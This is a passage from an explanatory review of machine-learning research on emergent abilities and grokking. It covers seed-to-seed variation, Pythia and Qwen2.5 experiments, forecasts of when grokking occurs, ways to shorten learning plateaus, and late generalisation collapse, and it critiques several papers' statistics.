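These results were measured at the end of training, so they do not show when each run learned the rule. Zhao and colleagues trained until performance on the familiar lengths had settled, so the failed runs were not simply stopped on an ordinary training plateau, but they might still have learned to handle longer numbers with more training.

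### A score without a threshold

The addition test is even stricter than the five-digit example because all 40 digits must be right. A network that gets each digit right 90% of the time would get about 1.5% of whole answers right, while one with 99.9% accuracy per digit would get about 96%. A modest spread in accuracy per digit could therefore look like two widely separated clusters of whole-answer accuracy.

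To check this, Zhao and colleagues took the lowest probability the network gave to any correct token in each answer, then averaged these values over all the test sums. This measure changes continuously, and the two clusters still appeared, more clearly for addition than for counting.

The check rules out an artificial cut-off between right and wrong as the cause of the two clusters, but it does not show how much of the answer the failed networks got wrong. One badly predicted digit can pull the measure down to near zero even if the other 39 are predicted with near certainty, so the clusters could still come from networks that differ on only a few digits. Zhao and colleagues chose this measure because errors are rare and an average over all digits would hide them.

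A grammar task gives clearer evidence that the clusters can be different solutions. The network has to turn a statement such as "The dog that can't swim can run" into the question "Can the dog that can't swim run?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and gives "Can't the dog that swim can run?" The training questions fit both rules, but the test questions fit only the correct one, so a network that always follows the simpler rule scores 0% on the test.

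With 80 seeds per setting, three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. Six-layer networks split into a large cluster at 100% and a smaller one at 0%. The split also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test for multiple peaks confirmed it. The deeper networks were more consistent, but some learned the wrong rule.

A mixture of failed and successful runs can turn a gradual change into a jump, but the grammar results show that the success rate can also change abruptly. When Zhao and colleagues increased the share of training sentences that favour the correct rule, the average across runs jumped from near 0% to about 80% once that share reached 10%. The success rate must have changed a great deal between two neighbouring training mixtures.

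### The smallest size that can succeed

One abrupt change remains in the addition task. Successful runs first appeared when the network had two heads or three layers, and they were already highly accurate at those sizes. Zhao and colleagues interpret this point as the minimum capacity needed for the task. They also measured how far the results at each size were from those of the largest network. This distance changed sharply at the same point, before success became the most common outcome.

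The exact size at which runs start to succeed is uncertain. An appendix describes the two-layer networks as strongly bimodal too, which would put the first successes one layer earlier. Rare successes can also be missed when the number of seeds is limited. If all 200 runs fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.9%, by the Wilson interval. At a true rate of 0.5%, all 200 runs would fail 37% of the time. The smallest size with an observed success is therefore an upper limit on the smallest size that can succeed.

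Some failures do seem to reflect a limit on what a network can compute. In the counting task, one-layer networks of every width tested were almost perfect on the lengths they had trained on, but every seed failed on longer sequences. One possible reason, suggested earlier by Wei and colleagues, is that a task with several sequential steps may need at least as many layers as steps. In that case, networks below a certain depth would lack the ability whatever the seed.

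### Restarting the top of Qwen2.5

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would be very expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with two pretrained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights. In each, they replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then trained the whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU-style questions. They used 80 reinitialisations per setting for the smaller model and 20 for the larger one.

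Accuracy and loss on MMLU both fell into separate clusters. When only 5% of the training data were MMLU questions, the loss showed differences among weak runs that were not visible in their accuracy. The distribution of ordinary language-modelling loss across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, which suggests that the clusters reflect differences in question answering rather than in the general quality of the runs.

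The experiment doesn't show that pretraining from scratch would produce the same clusters. All the runs started with the same trained lower layers, which already held most of the model's knowledge of language and of the subjects in the test. Only the top layers started from random weights, and the model had to relearn how to use the layers below them. Zhao and colleagues attribute the sudden improvements on MMLU to learning how to give an answer in the required format. The runs may therefore have differed more in whether they relearned the format than in their knowledge.

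This shortcut could make the measured variation too high or too low. Sharing the lower layers removes differences that would normally arise during pretraining, but damaging a trained model may create a difficulty absent from normal training. The experiment also varied the share of MMLU questions at only two model sizes, so it is better evidence about the effect of data than of size.

### Models pretrained from scratch

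The largest public set of repeated pretraining runs shows much less variation. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the Pythia family to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was generally consistent between seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both at the largest size. Their loss spiked suddenly during training, so they seem to have become unstable rather than never learned something.

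The test for unusual runs could easily have missed a mixture, though. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for runs more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. If half the runs succeed and half fail, every run is only one standard deviation from the mean. Several benchmarks were also too hard for every model, so they could not have separated successful runs from failed ones.

Runs with different seeds often get different questions right even when their average scores are the same. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two runs agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa stayed near 0.5 from about step 10,000. If the answers were spread evenly over four options, two runs would give the same answer about 62% of the time. But disagreement on individual questions does not by itself imply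 that a whole skill is present in one run and absent in another.

Other pretraining studies disagree about how much benchmark averages vary:

- In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of five models with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of only about 0.008.
- In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights differed greatly in benchmark accuracy. Much of the variation remained when only the starting weights changed.
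- In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a model with 3 billion weights averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tasks.

A benchmark average can be stable across seeds even when the individual skills learned vary. If a benchmark tested 100 independent skills and each had a 50% chance of being learned, the average would vary between runs with a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points. But the spread among the three largest models is far smaller than that, so most of what their benchmarks measure must have been either learned in all three runs or missed in all three.

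### One skill in ten training runs

Tests of single skills are more revealing. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ten seeds at each Pythia size. Each model was given a string of numbers followed by most of the same string again, and had to supply the last token. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million weights. The time of learning also varied by seed, and larger models learned earlier on average.

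This supports the mixture account in models that had not been reinitialised. The jump during training also appears in the probability of the correct token, so it does not come from an all-or-nothing score. In one model with 410 million weights, that probability stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6 within a very short interval (Baherwani, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly*, 2026). Models of the same size had similar training losses, so the loss did not indicate which ones had the skill.

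The main weakness of these tests is that each used a single prompt. Baherwani and colleagues did this because models learn to handle different prompts for the same task at different times, which would blur the jump. But when they used several copying prompts, only seven of the ten largest models solved all of them, so the result that all ten succeeded partly reflects the choice of prompt. A curve for copying in general would also be smoother than the curve for one prompt.

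Baherwani and colleagues suggest that larger models succeed more often because they have more attention heads, each of which might learn the pattern the task requires. If each head had an independent 5% chance, a model with 8 heads would succeed 34% of the time, one with 16 heads 56% and one with 32 heads 81%. The success rate would rise gradually with size, as the mixture account requires. These percentages are only illustrative, since copying takes at least two heads working together.

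They tested the idea on a small task in which each of 16 output bits depends on three input bits. Adding heads consistently lowered the final loss, and even a network with 128 one-dimensional heads could learn the task. Adding layers did not help, and networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps. The effect of size on the success rate therefore depends on whether the extra weights go into heads or layers.

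The Pythia models in these tests have at most 410 million weights, and copying is a simple skill. Wei and colleagues described jumps in arithmetic and MMLU in models with at least 13 billion weights, and none of these repeated-run studies covers models that large. A mixture of failed and successful runs could have contributed to those jumps, but with only one run per size, researchers can't separate its effect from that of the score or of a real minimum size.

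## Can a transition be predicted or brought forward?

During a plateau, someone may want to know whether the network has begun to change internally, whether that change will ever show in its accuracy, and if so, when. A signal can be useful for one of these questions and useless for another. For example, a measure that always moves 1,000 steps before a transition can't be used to predict whether a transition will happen if it also moves in networks that never make one. Researchers have tested such signals mostly on grokking, and mostly on runs that had already finished.

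### Early signs

Some measures of hidden progress can give warning of a transition during a run, but others cannot because they depend on the finished solution. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) summarises earlier results on six operations modulo 97. The weights moved almost in a straight line, and the curvature of the loss at right angles to that line rose 10- to 1,000-fold, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalised. Suppressing the part of the gradient at right angles to the line prevented grokking. Boosting the curvature did not bring grokking forward, so a measure that predicts a transition may not offer a way to speed it up.

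*ILDR* (2026) looks instead at how cleanly a network's hidden states separate the possible answers. It argues that the weight norm is a poor early sign because it typically shifts only at or after the transition. But the most detailed forecast of grokking so far relies on the weight norm.

### The weight norm as a clock

*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, from May 2026, tracks V, the sum of the squared weights. Like *Omnigrok*, the paper assumes that a network generalises once its weights have shrunk far enough, here when V first falls to a threshold V\*. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, V would shrink at a rate of 2ηλ if nothing else acted on it. AdamW's gradient updates partly counteract the decay, so the paper multiplies this rate by a measured constant κ. The delay between memorising and generalising is then:

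delay ≈ ln(V_mem/V\*) / (2κηλ)

Here V_mem is the value of V when training accuracy reaches 99%. The constants κ = 0.252 and V\* = 2,501 come from ten runs with η = 0.001, λ = 1 and modulus 97. For a typical V_mem of 11,800, the formula gives about 3,100 steps, close to the number observed in those runs.

Tests on other settings are more informative. On 26 runs of a one-layer transformer with different learning rates and weight decays, the average error was 17.7%, although the slowest runs took 41 times as long as the fastest. The error was 18.0% when the test included networks without attention, and 23.3% over all 46 runs when it also included other moduli. The 18.0% figure is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because four of the ten calibration runs used networks without attention.

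Most of this accuracy comes from ηλ alone. Scaling the calibration runs' 3,000 steps in inverse proportion to ηλ, without using the norm, gives predictions that differ from the median times in the nine other transformer settings by about 23% on average. The paper also finds that V\* is close to a fixed share of V_mem within one architecture, and suggests building this into the law. But the logarithm would then be a constant, and measuring the norm would not improve the prediction.

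The formula is inaccurate when the threshold changes. For addition modulo 53, it predicts a delay of about 2,100 steps, but the networks grokked at around step 8,100. It also leaves out the amount of training data. In its study of spectral entropy, the same group used the same learning rate, weight decay and modulus, but trained on 20% of the pairs instead of 40%, in smaller batches. Those networks took 14,360 steps on average, and their norm rose and then levelled off instead of shrinking. The formula would give such a delay only if V started at about a thousand times the threshold, rather than five times. Kataria's power law, which does include the amount of data, predicts that halving the number of pairs makes the delay roughly four times as long, which is much closer to the actual difference.

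With one value of κ for all seeds, the law predicts the typical delay for a setting but also can't identify which seeds will be late. Across 13 seeds with identical settings, the middle half of the fitted values of κ ran from 0.27 to 0.42. At the same norm, a run with a κ of 0.42 would need only 64% as many steps as one with 0.27.

The accuracy threshold used to mark the transition also matters. In a two-layer transformer, 29 seeds first reached 95% accuracy between steps 2,040 and 4,240, but nine of them didn't reach 99% until between steps 5,700 and 46,880. In these nine, the norm had shrunk too far and grew back while accuracy stayed just below 99%. With new constants fitted to the other 20 seeds, the law predicted the timing of the nine transitions to within 15.5% on average, but only for the 95% threshold, which the researchers adopted after seeing the results at 99%.

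Interventions confirm that shrinkage matters in these networks. All three ordinary runs grokked, but none of six did within 30,000 steps when the researchers held the norm fixed or switched off weight decay after memorisation. However, shrinking the weights by hand did not make grokking happen sooner. Multiplying every weight by 0.9 reduces V by 19%, which by the formula should bring grokking forward by about 420 steps. Over three pairs of runs, the median change was a delay of 80 steps, with a 95% interval from 353 steps earlier to 419 later.

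The paper's explanation is that the weights must also turn by about 47° from their direction at memorisation, and uniform shrinking leaves their direction unchanged. In the six blocked runs, they turned by only 10° to 13°. The norm is therefore more an indicator of the transition's timing than its cause.

### Spectral entropy

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, from April 2026, tracks the hidden states instead of the weights. It measures how the activations in the last hidden layer vary across examples. If p_k is the share of the variance along the k-th of d independent directions, the normalised entropy is:

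H = −Σ p_k ln p_k / ln d

H is 1 when the variance is spread evenly over all directions and 0 when it lies along only one. Over ten seeds, H fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 when the network grokked. With d = 128, as in these transformers, this is equivalent to going from an even spread over about 44 directions to one over about 19.

The paper calls 0.609 a critical threshold and reports that H fell below it before generalisation in every run. That cannot be right, because 0.609 is the average value of H at grokking. H declined steadily until then, and in at least one run it was still 0.654 when the network grokked. The reported warning time of 1,020 steps comes from a different sign, a drop in H of more than 0.05 within five measurements. This drop came before generalisation in all ten runs on addition, but in only five of ten on a task of combining permutations.

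To forecast the time left, the paper fits a curve to about 1,430 checkpoints from the ten runs:

steps left = 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

At H = 0.75 this gives about 9,700 steps left, and at H = 0.70 about 4,700. The fit explains 54% of the variance in the steps left, partly because anything that falls steadily during training will be related to the time remaining. H does better than the six other predictors in the paper, which include the weight norm but not the current step number.

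The headline error of 4.1% is misleading because it applies to a forecast made just before the network groks, when a guess of "now" would have almost no error. The paper's 95% range for an individual run is a better guide. That range is about ±6,000 steps, which is wide given that the average wait is 14,360 steps.

The paper also claims an average warning of 12,370 steps, counted from the first forecast that came within 20% of the right answer. But that forecast could be identified only after the transition had happened. At the starting value of H, the formula gives about 13,300 steps for every seed, which is close to the average wait. An early forecast can therefore look accurate without distinguishing one seed from another.

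The evidence that entropy affects the timing comes from an intervention. At every training step, the researchers mixed 10% of another example's hidden state into each example's own, which kept the variance more spread out. All ten runs still grokked, but after 19,420 steps on average instead of 14,360. When the researchers also held the norm to its usual course, 28 of 30 runs grokked, after an average of 22,664 steps. The norm is therefore unlikely to explain the delay, but mixing also gives the output layer a blend of two examples to classify, which could slow learning by itself. If mixing kept H above the threshold, as the paper says, the networks generalised without crossing it.

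### Whether it will happen at all

The same study includes a counterexample to using entropy to predict success. In a network without attention trained on addition modulo 41, H fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, yet accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. A transformer on the same task grokked at step 1,600. The paper suggests that the network without attention lacks a bias towards the right features. This can't be true of all networks without attention, since similar ones grokked in the first-passage study. Training also stopped at 80,000 steps, so the network may only have been slow to grok.

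The first-passage law was tested only on runs that grokked, so the test cannot show whether the law distinguishes runs that grok from runs that don't. The law can sometimes rule out grokking within a given number of steps. For example, with a weight decay of 0.01, it implies a wait of roughly 300,000 steps, and the network did not grok within 50,000.

In 2023, Notsawo and colleagues tried to use oscillations early in a network's loss curve to predict whether it would grok. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses these oscillations as a baseline in a more demanding test, which requires advance forecasts for individual seeds, with calibrated intervals and a blind, pre-registered check. Intervals are calibrated if, for instance, 90% intervals contain the true transition time in 90% of runs. The paper reports success with a forecaster that combines the weight norm with the timing of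 changes in the network's representations. One of the paper's own label-free spectral indicators failed when the researchers tried to confirm it, which is a good reason to be cautious about indicators that have only been fitted to finished runs.

The forecasts differ in what they need and how researchers tested them:

| Forecast | What it needs | How it was tested |
|---|---|---|
| Kataria's power law | Only the training settings | Fit to finished runs, then comparison with settings left out of the fit |
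| *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* | The norm at memorisation | Constants from ten runs, then comparison with 46 other finished runs |
| *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* | Entropy during the run | Fit to nine finished runs, then comparison with the tenth |
| *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* | Measurements during the run | Forecasts before the event, with a blind pre-registered check |

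In simple enough models, transitions can be predicted mathematically. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that grokking occurs in a form of linear regression with weight decay and give bounds on its delay in terms of the training settings. Tuning these settings can lengthen the delay or remove it. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, derive plateau lengths for another solvable model and conditions under which the model never reaches a given test accuracy. In that model, different causes can produce similar learning curves, so the shape of a curve alone may not show whether further training will help.

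### Repeating part of the data

Some of the ways to shorten a plateau change the network or its optimiser, such as lowering the attention temperature. Changing the data can work as well. In the model of Zucchet and colleagues, where only one of n tokens matters and each token has d numbers, w measures how well the network can turn that token into the answer. If g is the lead of the token's attention score over the others, then early in training:

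dw/dt = (1 + g)/(n√d)

dg/dt = w/(n√d)

Both soon grow as e^(t/(n√d)). The improvement in the loss depends on their product, which grows twice as fast in the exponent but starts at only about 1/(n√d). The time until the loss has fallen by a fraction ε is therefore about:

t = (n√d/2) ln(εn√d)

The loss should fall by 20% after about 13,700 units of time when the input has 512 tokens of 64 numbers each, and after about 6,200 when it has 256 tokens. Repeating the relevant token within the input has the same effect as shortening it.

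Tokens can also be repeated across examples. Suppose the relevant token is the same one with probability p and random otherwise. The network quickly learns what to do with this frequent token, which gives attention a useful signal, and better attention then helps it learn the other tokens. Zucchet and colleagues calculate that this divides the plateau's length by √(p²d + (1 − p)²). For d = 64 and p = 0.25, the plateau should be less than half as long, even when the test contains no repetition.

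They then trained ordinary two-layer transformers. Repeating the relevant token B times shortened the plateau by a factor of about B^0.8, so doubling the repetitions cut it by about 43%. The exponents differed from those of the simple model and depended on the optimiser and architecture, so the theory predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

The most realistic experiment used associative recall, in which a transformer sees pairs of tokens and then has to complete one of them. If the input contains the pair Z Y and ends with another Z, the answer is Y. Doubling the number of pairs made the ability take almost five times as long to emerge. Repetition within the input reduced that time by a factor of up to about 4, and using two tokens more often as the final query reduced it by a factor of up to about 2.

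This advantage can be temporary. In the simple model, training with a favoured token eventually becomes slower than training without one, because the network trains less on everything else. In associative recall, too much repetition also taught the transformers a shortcut, which was to choose the most frequent value. This often works when the queried token appears several times, but it fails on inputs without repetition. Some runs with heavy repetition recovered late in training, in a way that resembled grokking.

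One compromise is a curriculum that starts with repetitive data and becomes more varied once attention has formed. Zucchet and colleagues suggest something like this, pointing out that infants also encounter increasingly varied data, but they do not test it.

### Training on several tasks at once

Training on a greater variety of tasks can also shorten a plateau. *Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* (2024) trained transformers on combinations of six in-context learning tasks. Networks trained on a mixture left the plateau sooner than networks trained on a single task, even when some tasks in the mixture were much more common than others.

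*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) derives a speed-up of this kind for a single layer of linear attention. The network has to work out a hidden set of weights from examples in its input. In the diverse version, these weights come from one of two overlapping groups of directions, each with probability one half, while in the comparison they come from all the directions together. The network learns faster in the diverse version, probably because the shared directions are relevant to both tasks, so it trains on them more than on the rest.

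This is compatible with the benefit of repetition, because in both cases the network trains more on something it can reuse, either a familiar token or a direction common to two tasks. But the theory covers two closely related tasks in a very simple network, so it does not show that adding an unrelated task would help.

### Losing the ability again

Bringing a transition forward is less useful if the network later loses what it learned. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) reported such a loss after about 10 million training steps without weight decay. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) distinguished this loss from "ungrokking", in which a network forgets after researchers retrain it on a smaller dataset. This loss occurs without any change to the data. Training accuracy also stays high, unlike in the collapses that Janati and colleagues traced to rounding errors.

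*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) reports three settings in which networks learned to generalise and then got worse on unseen data as training continued. A network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, with initial weights eight times the usual size, generalised best after around a million steps and was much worse after 10 million. A one-layer transformer averaged 97% accuracy on unseen modular additions after grokking but 68% later in training, when its training accuracy was still 100%. A version of GPT-2 that had learned to combine pairs of facts also lost much of its accuracy on new combinations.

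A little weight decay made the fall on the digits much milder but did not eliminate it. These results show that a network can reach the general solution and then drift away from it with no sign of this in its training accuracy. They do not show how common the problem is in normal training, because the runs are very long and the digit network's main results come from one seed without weight decay.

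Prakash and Martin propose a detector that needs only the weights. They shuffle the entries of each weight matrix and compare the shuffled matrix's eigenvalues with those expected of a random matrix. Unusually large eigenvalues, which they call correlation traps, were absent before and during grokking and appeared as test accuracy fell. The modular addition network had about five per layer.

Prakash and Martin interpret the traps as structures that make the network overfit. But shuffling destroys any pattern in the weights' positions, so what survives must come from their values, such as a few very large weights or an average far from zero. Replacing individual traps with random vectors usually lowered test accuracy or hardly changed it, so removing them is not a reliable way to improve generalisation. They also found many traps in OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b,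 but acknowledge that this alone does not show that those models have lost any ability to generalise.
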